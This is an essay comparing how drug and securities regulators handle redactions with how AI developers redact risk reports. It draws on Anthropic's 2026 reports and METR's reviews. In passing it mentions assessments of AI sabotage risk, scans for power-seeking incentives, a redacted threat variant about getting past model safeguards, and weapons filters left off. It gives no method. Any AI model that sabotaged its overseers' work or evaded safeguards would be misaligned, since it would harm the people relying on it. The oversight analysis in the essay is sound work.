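# Redacted Clinical Study Reports and Confidential Securities Filings as Precedents for AI Disclosure

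## What is published, what is withheld and who sees the rest

Drug companies, companies that raise money from investors and developers of advanced AI systems all publish claims about safety or risk but withhold part of the supporting evidence. Regulators in medicine and finance have long dealt with this. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses drugs, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees what companies tell investors. Each agency has rules on what a company may remove from a document before the public reads it. AI developers began publishing comparable documents much more recently, and so far they largely decide for themselves what to remove. Readers of redacted AI risk reports can therefore learn from the older rules and from how outside analysts worked around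 the gaps.

### Four documents

A clinical study report is the full account of a clinical trial that a company submits to regulators, often thousands of pages long with its appendices. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication*, the package that the public can read normally contains a critical overview of the clinical data, a detailed factual summary, the study reports and three appendices to those reports. The appendices are the protocol (the plan of the trial), a sample of the form on which investigators record one patient's data, and documentation of the statistical methods. In the text and tables, light blue boxes marked PPD in black cover personal data, and black boxes marked CCI in red cover commercially confidential information, meaning non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. The agency has published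 these packages since October 2016, though it paused publication for a period for all medicines except those for COVID-19.

When a company applies to sell a drug, the FDA's physicians, statisticians and other specialists each write an assessment of the company's evidence for the agency's review file. If the drug is approved, the FDA posts these assessments with some passages redacted. If the agency will not approve the application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which might list a trial that failed to show a benefit, an unexplained pattern of side effects or a fault at a factory. The letter is valuable to outsiders because it records the objections of people who had access to the whole application.

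A material contract is an agreement important enough to a company's business that securities law requires the company to file it publicly as an exhibit. In a licence agreement between a small biotechnology firm and a large manufacturer, for instance, an investor may be able to read every clause on deliveries and disputes but find bracketed asterisks in place of the royalty rate. Under the SEC staff guidance *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), a company that applies for confidential treatment must mark each omission and may not omit anything material, meaning anything likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision.

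An AI risk report is a developer's published assessment of how likely its models are to contribute to catastrophic harm. The February *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers four dangers in 104 pages: sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, automated research that makes technical progress too fast, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. Its verdicts range from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In the chapter on known weapons, Anthropic considers eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model despite its safeguards. For seven of them, it explains why it thinks the threat is rare, unlikely or hard to carry out. The entry for the other, threat variant 7, contains only the bracketed word "redacted". One section on safeguards and a whole appendix are also redacted, and Anthropic says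 it removed the appendix "for public safety considerations".

The party making the claim in these documents usually also holds the evidence and gains if readers accept the conclusion. A drug company wants approval and sales, and a company with listed shares wants investors' money. Anthropic went on from its low risk ratings in February to judge that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It has since filed to sell shares to the public, as the blogger thezvi mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The FDA's file is a partial exception because the agency writes it, but the trial data still come from the applicant. These incentives don't make the claims false, but a reader cannot tell from a blank alone whether it hides a legitimate secret or an unwelcome fact.

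### Three grounds for withholding

Personal privacy is the least disputed reason for withholding information. Patients who took part in a trial did not agree to let strangers identify them, and European data protection law requires companies to anonymise the reports. Anonymisation can remove details that a reader may need to judge whether a drug caused an injury, such as a patient's age, medical history and dates of treatment. The EMA therefore publishes an anonymisation report with each package, in which the company describes its methods and how much they reduce the usefulness of the data. Privacy rarely comes up in AI risk reports, which are mostly about models and safeguards.

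Commercial interest covers prices, manufacturing processes, training methods and anything else a competitor could use. It accounts for most of what companies remove from securities exhibits. The EMA lets companies withhold much less on this ground in clinical reports, because it considers clinical data generally not to be commercially confidential and requires companies to justify each exception.

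The remaining ground for withholding text is danger to the public from information hazards, which are risks that arise because true information spreads. Examples include a working method for getting past a model's safeguards and a missing step in the production of a pathogen. The usual worry about corporate documents is that they are inaccurate, but here accuracy makes the harm worse. The people at risk are neither the company nor its readers, and nobody can recall the information once it is out. Drug and securities regulators seldom face this problem, because a table of side effects or a royalty rate does not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives both danger and commercial sensitivity as reasons for removing text.

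Commercial and safety reasons for withholding information can be hard to separate. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, access to internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that the company described its aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the details were commercially sensitive and that they might give others a road map for going faster, which would add to the danger. Both reasons may well be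 true, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot know whether the safety reason would have been enough without the commercial one. The EMA's use of two kinds of redaction box at least commits the company to one ground for each removal.

### Redaction and omission

A redaction is a marked removal of text from a published document. The mark shows readers where text was removed and sometimes why. An omission leaves out relevant information without a mark, so readers can't tell that anything is missing. SEC staff also use "omit" for marked removals, but here a row of asterisks in a contract counts as a redaction. Readers of Anthropic's February report know that the case against one of eight threats is missing, so they can give the overall verdict less weight.

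The same report also had a much larger gap that was not marked as a redaction. Its passage on access controls listed the users Anthropic had exempted from the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons: a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government customers on classified networks, and "a few hundred" others. A footnote marked a redaction at that last figure, but the list left out the outside contractors who converse with models and rate their answers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap in its next risk report, in August. The filters had not run on any traffic through those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

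Anthropic's staff later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company still revised its February verdict from "very low" to "low". Anthropic says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Such an omission requires no intent to deceive, and studying the report's redactions would not have helped readers find it.

An unflagged removal is an omission to the ordinary reader, even if a reviewer knows about it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR noted this explicitly only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the exercise silently before it had approved any of its information for publication. METR points out that the arrangement did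 not provide robust accountability.

A published report also gives no sign of what a company tells its reviewer privately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses five redacted passages, but METR also learned things from correspondence that were in neither the redacted nor the unredacted version of the report. For example, an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 per cent of training environments. METR considered this minor because Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of the unscanned environments. It did not examine whether Anthropic should have included each such item in the report.

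Disclosure rules can also exclude whole classes of material. The EMA's policy excludes individual reports of suspected side effects after a drug is on sale, and trials by independent investigators that nobody submitted to the agency. No redaction box in a clinical study report marks these omissions, so a reader has to know the policy to know that the material exists.

### Who sees the full text

How much a redaction matters depends partly on whether anyone outside the company has read the words underneath it.

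| Document | Who writes it | Who outside the company sees the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study report | The drug company | The regulator: EMA staff hold the full report and review each proposed redaction |
| FDA review file and complete response letter | FDA staff | The regulator: FDA staff hold the file and the application behind it |
| Material contract in a securities filing | The company and the other party to the contract | SEC staff, always under the older procedure and only on request under the newer one; if they do not ask, nobody but the other party |
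| AI risk report | The AI developer | A reviewer whom the developer admits by agreement; without one, nobody |

Under the older procedure for redacting a contract in a securities filing, a company sends the SEC an unredacted copy with its arguments for secrecy. Since 2019, most companies have been able to file the redacted exhibit alone, and SEC staff write that most now do. Both procedures forbid companies to withhold material information, but often no official has compared the public text with the original.

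The AI row depends on the developer's choices. This report uses "full-text reviewer" for an outside person or body allowed to read the unredacted report and publish a judgment on it. The terms of that permission vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. For the assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR can criticise a redaction, but it lacks a regulator's power to get one reversed. SEC staff can demand an amended filing if a company has cut too much, and drug companies revise their documents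 in line with the EMA's recommendations before the agency publishes them.

### What it means to verify a claim

An outsider verifies a claim by obtaining the evidence for it, or producing equivalent evidence independently, and reaching the conclusion without taking the company's word for any step that matters. The evidence must be capable of showing that the claim is wrong. It is easier to check whether a document is consistent with itself and with the company's other statements. A contradiction is a sign that something is wrong, but a false account can also be consistent. Plausibility is a weaker test than either, since it means only that the claim fits what the reader already believed.

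In February, for example, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low". It based this on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and part of the evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. An outsider might find this result plausible, because staff said the model could not manage itself through ambiguous week-long tasks.

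The model scored 0.613 on a suite of research tasks, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only below 0.6. The test therefore no longer supported the verdict, and Anthropic had to rely more on the survey. Readers can learn this from the published text alone, but to verify the verdict they would need the survey responses and an account of how Anthropic picked the respondents or, better, an independent test of the model on long tasks. METR, in its review of the sabotage report on the same model, doubted that a small survey of employees would reliably catch worrying new capabilities.

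The unredacted report is an argument about evidence kept elsewhere, so reading it does not verify its claims. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version. For the November assessment, METR had internal data from a period of about 11 weeks and interviews with employees. That brought METR much closer to verification, but everyone else has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, though ETV Bharat reported that METR said the redactions left the public relying on its judgment "more than we consider ideal".

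The extra access changed the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the August report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A reader of that version could have suspected this but would have lacked the internal data to show it.

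## How the European Medicines Agency tests each proposed redaction

The European Medicines Agency can refuse a drug company's redaction before a clinical study report goes online. Under the agency's Policy 0070, a company must explain in writing why it wants to withhold each passage on commercial grounds. Agency staff, who can read the passage, then accept or reject the request. By contrast, METR can object when Anthropic redacts a passage, but it cannot make the company restore the text.

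### From requests to routine publication

The agency first opened its trial documents only to people who asked for them. EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold. In November 2010, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about those institutions, closed an inquiry into a complaint against the agency. The agency adopted Policy 0043, its rules for answering requests, that month. According to Mondaq's *Transparency of pre clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*, the agency has since said that it does not consider trial data commercially confidential and has released a substantial amount.

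Access on request helps only people who know what to ask for and can wait for an answer. A long dispute over unpublished trials of the influenza drug oseltamivir added to pressure for routine publication, and the agency's management board adopted Policy 0070 in October 2014. The policy covers applications that companies withdrew as well as successful ones, so readers can also study drugs that never reached the market. Pink Sheet's *EMA's Walks Fine Line On How It Will Publish Clinical Study Reports* reported that the agency stressed that commercial redactions would be rare, while critics said it was still favouring the industry.

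### The company's proposal

The agency first sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) gives the company 14 days to agree to the list or explain, with page numbers, why something falls outside the policy. The company then submits a redaction proposal. The redaction boxes are see-through at this stage, so agency staff can read the words the company wants to cover.

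Each report with proposed commercial redactions needs its own justification table. The agency sends the proposal back if the company highlights a passage without explaining it in the table. Staff do not check a report for commercial redactions if the company proposes none.

EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* allows a redaction only if the information is not already public and its release would threaten a legitimate economic interest of the company. The agency had to settle on a working definition of confidential information because, as it says in BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*, EU legislation contains no agreed or binding one.

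The guidance also lists information that the agency does not regard as commercially confidential. The list includes:

- the outcomes a trial set out to measure, and the reasons for its planned size
- changes to the trial's protocol, and the reasons for them
- the statistical methods, including how the company dealt with missing data
- the purpose and results of audits and inspections
- adverse reactions, whether or not the approved product information mentions them.

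An outside analyst needs most of this to judge a trial. For instance, a company might change the trial's main outcome halfway through because the original one was going badly, and only the protocol and its amendments would show the change.

In the justification table, the company gives the page and section, copies the exact text it wants to remove and explains why that text is confidential. The last two columns are for the agency's decision and reasons. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2023), the company also ticks a box to confirm that it has searched public sources for the information. The minimum search covers the company's own website, trial registries, the websites of regulators in other countries and the scientific literature. Until 2025 the company also used another column to state which category of potentially confidential information the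 text belonged to. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) records that the agency dropped this column.

In its justification, a company must refer clearly to the text in question, point out what is innovative about it compared with common knowledge in the field, name the development programme concerned, and explain how disclosure would damage the company's interests. EMA's guidance gives 11 examples of inadequate justifications. In one, the company argues only that nobody has published the data. In another, it argues that the method took a lot of time and money to develop. In several, the company does little more than call the information confidential.

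Two of the failed examples concern safety. One company argued that readers could take the information out of context and be misled about the product's safety. Another said only that the text was safety information not included in the approved product information. If the agency accepted either argument, companies could remove the findings that an outside safety reviewer would most want to see.

### One row, written twice

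This example is invented, including the drug, the text and the agency's decisions. Suppose a company sells an arthritis drug, and its clinical study report contains this paragraph: "Two patients on the higher dose developed liver injury, so later trials will use 10 mg. The first of these, in uveitis, will start in March 2028." Uveitis is an inflammation of the eye.

| Column (invented example) | First attempt | Second attempt |
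|---|---|---|
| Page and section | Page 141, Discussion | Page 141, Discussion |
| Text proposed for redaction | The whole paragraph | "in uveitis" and "in March 2028" |
| Company's justification | This paragraph is competitively sensitive. Its release would harm our commercial interests. | We have not announced our uveitis programme, and we found no mention of it in registries, on regulators' websites or in the literature. No company has published a trial of this class of drug in uveitis. Two competitors sell drugs of the same class. If they knew the disease and the date, they could start first and recruit patients from the few clinics that specialise in it. |
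| Agency's decision | Rejected | Accepted |
| Agency's reasons | The public needs the liver findings to understand the drug's safety. The company has not shown any specific harm. | The text is limited to an unannounced plan, and the company has explained how a competitor could use it. |

The first attempt redacts a safety finding and the reason for a change of dose to protect a few words about a future trial. It also leaves out who would use the information and how. The second attempt leaves the liver injuries visible and includes claims that the agency's staff can check. If they found a press release about the uveitis trial, they would reject this version too, because the information would already be public.

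Companies can't usually avoid this work by redacting more text. According to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data*, the agency said at a webinar before the 2023 relaunch that it would not accept redactions of entire paragraphs or pages. The written rules are slightly softer and allow such redactions if the company can properly justify them.

### From decision to publication

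The timetable in EMA's 2023 document runs for up to 84 days from the day the company submits its proposal. The agency first checks that the package is complete, and by day 47 it returns the justification tables with a decision on each item. If staff ask for clarification and the company doesn't supply it, they reject the redaction. The company has until day 54 to agree or disagree, and until day 74 to submit the final version, now with opaque boxes. The agency checks this version, then publishes it with a watermark on each page that forbids commercial use. A company that fails to deliver can expect a notice of non-compliance on the agency's website.

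The final check matters because companies make mistakes. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers 54 regulatory procedures (applications to sell a drug or extend its use). In 19 of them, the company submitted a final package that the agency could not publish. The most common problem was with the redaction of personal data, but some companies had removed pages that belonged in the package or had not correctly applied the agency's decisions on commercial redactions.

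The agency does not publish the completed justification tables. A box labelled CCI in a published report shows that the company claimed a commercial reason for the redaction and, normally, that the agency accepted the claim. Readers cannot see the company's argument, so they cannot tell whether the agency was too generous. An AI developer could improve on this by publishing at least a general reason for each removal.

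### How many redactions the agency refuses

Companies asked for commercial redactions in 28 of the 54 procedures in that first year. They made 454 proposals, and the agency rejected 345 (76 per cent). EMA counts a proposal once per document, however many times the text appears in it. The agency uses five codes to explain its refusals and can apply more than one to the same proposal.

| Code | Reason for refusal | Times used in the first year |
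|---|---|---|
| 01 | The information is already public | 172 |
| 02 | It is common knowledge, with no innovative feature | 61 |
| 03 | Disclosure is in the public interest | 57 |
| 04 | The justification is insufficient | 216 |
| 05 | The justification does not match the text | 50 |

The most common fault by far was a weak justification. Some companies may have had a good reason and explained it badly, so these refusals don't prove that all of the information was harmless to publish. Companies had less excuse for the 172 redactions refused because the information was already public. The agency concluded that companies were not routinely checking whether information was public before they filled in the tables.

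Of the 109 redactions that the agency accepted, 60 covered clinical information and 49 covered the make-up and manufacture of the product. Most of the clinical redactions covered details of laboratory methods (24), development plans (18) and contracts with suppliers (11). Only 134 of the 1,308,244 published pages, about 0.01 per cent, carried a commercial redaction. Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*, gave the same percentage for COVID-19 medicines. The agency published 46 COVID-19 procedures in 2022. Companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of them, and the agency accepted some in three.

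These are the agency's own figures, and page counts are a poor measure of importance, since one missing number could matter more than 100 pages of routine tables. But most of the accepted categories cover information that a reader doesn't need to judge whether a drug is safe, and the rules keep the trial's design and results unredacted. The figures suggest that companies ask for far more secrecy than they can justify when they have to explain each request.

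Strict review may also encourage companies to leave information out of their reports. In Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*, a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised that the safest way to protect confidential information was to leave it out. That can be harmless when the information, such as a supplier's prices, has no place in an account of a clinical trial. But unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no visible mark in the report, and the agency's redaction figures do not count it. The main safeguard is that the company needs the same report to persuade the regulator to approve the drug, so it takes a risk if it leaves out something the assessors need.

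### Redactions that expire

In a blinded trial, patients and often their doctors do not know who is receiving which treatment, so their expectations do not affect the results. A company may apply for approval using interim results while the trial is still running, and publishing those results early could damage the trial. For example, patients who learned that the drug seemed to work might leave to get it elsewhere, and doctors who could guess a patient's treatment might record symptoms differently.

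If a trial is still blinded, the agency publishes the report but lets the company redact results that could unblind it. The company must explain these extra redactions in its anonymisation report. The agency used them for COVID-19 products under the label BLD, and added guidance on them in May 2025. EMA's summary of the changes describes the redactions as temporary and limits them to trials that are still blinded when the report is published. The reason for redacting the results ends once the trial is unblinded.

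Commercial redactions have no such built-in end, though the agency recognises that commercial secrets can lose their value. If a company submits a report again as part of a later application, staff assess its commercial redactions afresh, even if the agency has already published the report. A plan for a new trial may have been confidential the first time but would no longer qualify for redaction once the trial appeared in a public registry. A report that nobody resubmits is not reassessed in this way, so its redactions may remain long after the information has stopped being confidential.

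### What privacy redactions cost the reader

The count of 134 pages excludes redactions for personal privacy, which can reduce a report's usefulness more. Companies have to remove names and other direct identifiers, which analysts rarely need. They must also deal with indirect identifiers such as age, sex, country and dates of clinic visits, because someone could combine these to recognise a patient.

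One method in EMA's guidance calculates this risk for a patient by dividing 1 by the number of trial participants who share the same indirect identifiers. The guidance recommends a maximum of 0.09 for any patient in a published report. Suppose a 47-year-old woman in Portugal shares her age, sex and country with four other participants. Her risk is 1 in 5, or 0.2, which is too high. If the company replaces her exact age with "40 to 49" and the group grows to 12, her risk falls to about 0.083 and the company can publish the other details. A company may choose a different limit if it gives a reason.

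Methods that reduce risk by the same amount can remove very different amounts of useful information. If a company blacks out every date in the account of a patient with liver damage, an analyst cannot tell whether the damage began before or after the first dose. If the company replaces the dates with the number of days since treatment began, the analyst can still work out the order of events. The May 2025 guidance gives more advice on which details to keep and which to transform in this way.

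The agency says companies should not routinely remove patients' case histories in full. They should normally leave the names of adverse events readable in both the case histories and the summary tables. If a company needs to redact a whole case history, it must justify this in its anonymisation report and explain how it affects the usefulness of the data. Rare diseases are especially difficult because a trial with 30 patients might not have 12 who share even a few basic details.

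EMA staff review the anonymisation report, send comments and expect the company to answer them, but the agency says it does not formally endorse the company's approach or the level of anonymisation. This is weaker control than the item-by-item decisions on commercial redactions, and it applies to material that can be essential for a safety review. Researchers the agency invited to its consultations on the policy wrote in The BMJ that they were particularly concerned about anonymisation and redactions in clinical study reports.

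### Companies in court

Drug companies challenged the release of trial documents before Policy 0070 existed. Other parties had requested documents about drugs made by AbbVie and InterMune under the access rules, and in April 2013 the president of the EU's General Court temporarily stopped the agency from releasing them. In November the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the higher court, set those orders aside and sent the matter back for a new decision. Temporary orders like these apply only while a case is running, and judges sometimes grant them because a company's later win can't make published documents confidential again.

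The larger question was whether the agency should presume that clinical study reports are confidential. EU courts had already allowed institutions to apply a general presumption of confidentiality to some kinds of file, such as those in merger cases. Such a presumption lets an institution refuse to release a whole class of documents without examining each one, and anyone who wants a document must show why the presumption should not apply. After one court defeat for the agency, Pink Sheet reported that the agency might have to re-examine whether trial data should be presumed confidential.

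The Court of Justice decided the matter in two cases on 22 January 2020. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA*, the company objected to the release of a clinical study report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA* concerned toxicology reports on Bravecto, a treatment for fleas and ticks in dogs. The companies in both cases had lost in the General Court and argued on appeal that a general presumption should have protected their reports. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the Court, had largely agreed with them.

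The Court dismissed both appeals. It held that an institution may rely on a general presumption but can always examine the documents individually instead. A company that objects to disclosure must therefore explain how it would specifically and actually harm the company's commercial interests. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. Claiming that the whole report is valuable to competitors is not enough if the company can't identify the passages that would cause the harm.

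Both cases arose from requests for access, but their reasoning also supports the justification table. An agency official quoted in RAPS's *EMA transparency new clinical reports go live* said that the agency takes the same approach to commercial redactions for requests and routine publication, and that there "can be no general presumption of confidentiality". The Court, however, let the agency decide against using such a presumption without ruling that using one would be unlawful, so this part of the agency's openness remains a policy choice.

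A company can go to court to challenge the agency's rejection of a redaction under Policy 0070. If it applies for interim relief, the agency publishes the report with the disputed passages redacted as the company proposed, then replaces it with a new version after the court rules on the application. The public can read the rest of the report in the meantime.

### The industry's case for more protection

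Companies have a serious argument that the report as a whole is valuable even if each fact in it is available elsewhere, because a rival could still learn a great deal from seeing how the company designed its trials, dealt with regulators' objections and presented the results. PTC argued that its report would give competitors a road map for their own applications. The agency's guidance includes a similar argument among its examples of failed justifications, that no public source brings together the purpose and timing of a company's discussions with health authorities in the same way.

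The item-by-item test works poorly for this kind of harm, because the harm may not come from any single sentence. The watermark against commercial use offers some protection, but a company would have to discover that a rival had used its report and then prove it. Yet if companies could redact material because the report as a whole is valuable, they could withhold nearly all of it. Much of the supposed road map also just follows scientific guidelines that anyone can read. On these facts, the agency's preference for disclosure seems right to me, because doctors and patients rely on the trials, but it does harm companies in a way that the redaction figures don't capture.

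EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, also objected to the amount of work. In comments on the draft guidance, it warned that the new requirements might affect other activities related to approval, and suggested that the agency review commercial redactions only when somebody asked for the document. This would have saved effort on reports that nobody reads. But in most cases the agency would have published the company's redactions unchecked, much as the SEC does with contracts under its newer procedure. Under this proposal, 345 redactions that the agency refused in the first year could have stayed in place until a reader challenged them. Readers can't easily know which redactions to challenge, because they can't see the text underneath.

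### Suspension, relaunch and present scope

The agency also struggled to sustain this work. Policy 0070 originally called for publication within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a medicine, but the agency lacked the staff to meet this target in the first year. In December 2018 it suspended the programme while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It restarted publication during the pandemic, but only for COVID-19 medicines. For these it published data from every kind of regulatory procedure, because companies were submitting new results frequently and the reviews were unusually fast.

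The agency relaunched the programme for other medicines in September 2023, starting with new active substances. The deadline is now 120 days after the agency's scientific committee gives its opinion. Since May 2025 the policy has also covered new forms and strengths of existing medicines, and applications to use them for additional conditions. The agency had planned to include generic medicines and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) at this stage, but its management board decided in December 2024 to exclude them.

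The suspension left a gap in the public record because most medicines that the agency's committee assessed between late 2018 and September 2023 were unrelated to COVID-19. Anyone who wants to read their clinical study reports generally has to request them under the older policy, which can be slow. Applied Clinical Trials reported that Prescrire, an independent French drug journal, wanted the agency to have more resources so that it had no excuse for delays. Prescrire also called for "strict oversight and close monitoring" of redactions, and blamed the withholding of information partly on regulators' fear of being sued by drug companies.

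The agency has never begun the planned second phase of Policy 0070, in which it would publish data on individual patients. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* reports that that phase is unlikely to begin soon. Analysts can check a company's account of its methods and results in great detail, but without the patients' original records they usually cannot rerun the analysis.

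## How outsiders obtain safety findings withheld by the FDA

The FDA routinely publishes its staff's reviews of the drugs it approves, but not the clinical study reports that companies send it. Anyone who wants those reports normally has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on public access to federal records, and may have to sue. Outsiders long had to rely on companies to explain why the FDA had rejected their drugs. The agency began publishing its rejection letters in bulk in 2025, but has not done so steadily.

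### What the FDA publishes after it approves a drug

The FDA posts an approved drug's review file on its Drugs@FDA website. Besides the staff's assessments, the file often contains any complete response letters the company received before approval. It may also contain a refuse-to-file letter, which the FDA sends when it considers an application too incomplete to review.

In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, FDA researchers found that the agency typically posts a drug's file several years after it sends a refuse-to-file letter. If the drug never wins approval, the FDA posts no file. *Reviving the FDA's Authority* criticises the agency's earlier openness initiatives for covering only drugs that reached the market. A safety problem in a failed drug may still matter to patients who take a similar approved drug. The EMA's policy, by contrast, also covers applications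 that companies withdrew.

### How US law defines a commercial secret

Under FOIA, an agency must release a record unless an exemption applies, and must justify each refusal. Exemption 4 protects "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or ...". A company counts as a person, and trial data usually count as commercial, so disputes over trial reports tend to be about whether the data are "confidential".

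For decades most courts followed *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), which treated information as confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on food stamp spending at individual shops. According to the Southern District of New York's *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2020), information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

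*Argus Leader* helps companies because its test for confidentiality depends largely on how they treat their own documents, which they control. A company that limits access to its trial results and makes contractors sign nondisclosure agreements has met most of the test.

Under a rule Congress had already enacted, an agency answering a request made after June 2016 may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The Supreme Court did not say in *Argus Leader* what this rule added to Exemption 4.

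Suppose a trial report contains a table of heart problems that nobody outside the company and its contractors has seen. To withhold the table under the 1974 test, the FDA would have had to show that releasing it risked substantial competitive harm or the loss of access to such information in future. Under *Argus Leader* alone, the FDA could withhold it because the company kept it private and expected the FDA to do the same. Under the 2016 rule, the FDA must also explain how releasing the table would hurt the company, unless another law forbids its release.

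Whether doctors or patients need the table is not a factor in any of these tests. The EMA, by contrast, can refuse a redaction because disclosure is in the public interest.

### How a requester argued for trial reports and lost

The case that tested the 2016 rule concerned eteplirsen, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that affects boys and young men. Sarepta had run two mid-stage studies on the same 12 patients. FDA reviewers from several offices unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in those studies. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, overruled them, and the agency approved the drug in September 2016.

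Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, asked for the records that December and sued in May 2017. The FDA sent the two clinical study reports to Sarepta, which proposed redactions and drafted an index of its reasons. The agency removed a few redactions and accepted the rest because Sarepta said disclosure would cause competitive harm. By the end of 2017, the agency had released about 45,000 pages, some of them redacted.

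Seife challenged redactions of the studies' procedures, their results, exploratory endpoints (additional outcomes a company measures to guide later research) and adverse events classed as unrelated to the drug. The adverse events matter for safety because an outsider cannot check whether an event was really unrelated without reading about it.

Seife's main argument in the district court was that Sarepta had given up confidentiality by applying to the EMA, which it knew would publish the data. The judge replied that Seife had not shown that the EMA's published assessment contained the same information as the redacted passages. Seife also pointed out that Sarepta had shared information with outside collaborators, but they had signed nondisclosure agreements. He said he could reconstruct or guess some of the redacted text from public sources, an argument the judge had already rejected. Some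 information had become public after the FDA answered the request, but courts generally judge an agency's answer as of the time the agency gave it.

These failures show how hard it is for a requester to challenge redactions. The judge began by presuming that the FDA's sworn statements were made in good faith, and needed only to find the agency's reasons for withholding material "logical and plausible". Seife had to contradict people who had read passages he could not see. He received an index of the withheld material, however, which gave him something specific to dispute. The lawsuit also led to further releases, because the judge ordered Sarepta to check its redactions again and some of the information turned out to be public already.

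On appeal, Seife conceded that Exemption 4 covered the material, but argued that the 2016 rule required the FDA to show a loss in the economic value of Sarepta's information, calculated like damages in a lawsuit. The FDA and Sarepta replied that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On that view, almost any disclosure of secret information would cause the required harm, and the 2016 rule would have very little effect.

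In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects a submitter's commercial or financial interests in information of a kind that its owner keeps confidential. An agency therefore cannot withhold information solely because disclosure would end its secrecy, but it does not have to estimate the harm in dollars. Sarepta had argued that competitors could copy its study design, build their own comparison data, learn which outcomes it might pursue and see how it analysed adverse events. The court found that disclosure would foreseeably harm the company's interests, so the redactions stayed.

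Perez (2022), in *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning*, reported the ruling as a precedent that forces companies to justify their claims of commercial harm. But the law firm Crowell & Moring stressed in *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of “Competitive Harm”* (2022) that the harm no longer has to be "substantial". The ruling left Seife unable to read the disputed passages more than five years after he asked for them.

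He might have done better in Europe. PTC tried to block the release there of its report on Translarna, a drug for the same disease, but failed because it had not shown specific harm. The American judges accepted a more general account of how competitors could use the information.

### When delay has the same effect as refusal

A requester may be entitled to most of a file and still wait years to read it. In August 2021, a few days after the FDA approved Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, a group called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked the agency for its records on the vaccine, then sued for faster release.

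The file ran to about 450,000 pages, and the FDA proposed to release 500 pages a month after an initial batch. At that rate, the full release would have taken roughly 75 years. The agency's staff had to check each page for trade secrets and personal information, and the office responsible had ten employees and about 400 other pending requests. In January 2022, Judge Mark Pittman of the federal district court in Fort Worth, Texas, ordered the FDA to release 55,000 pages a month. That reduced the wait to a little over eight months, though he later allowed the agency to start more slowly.

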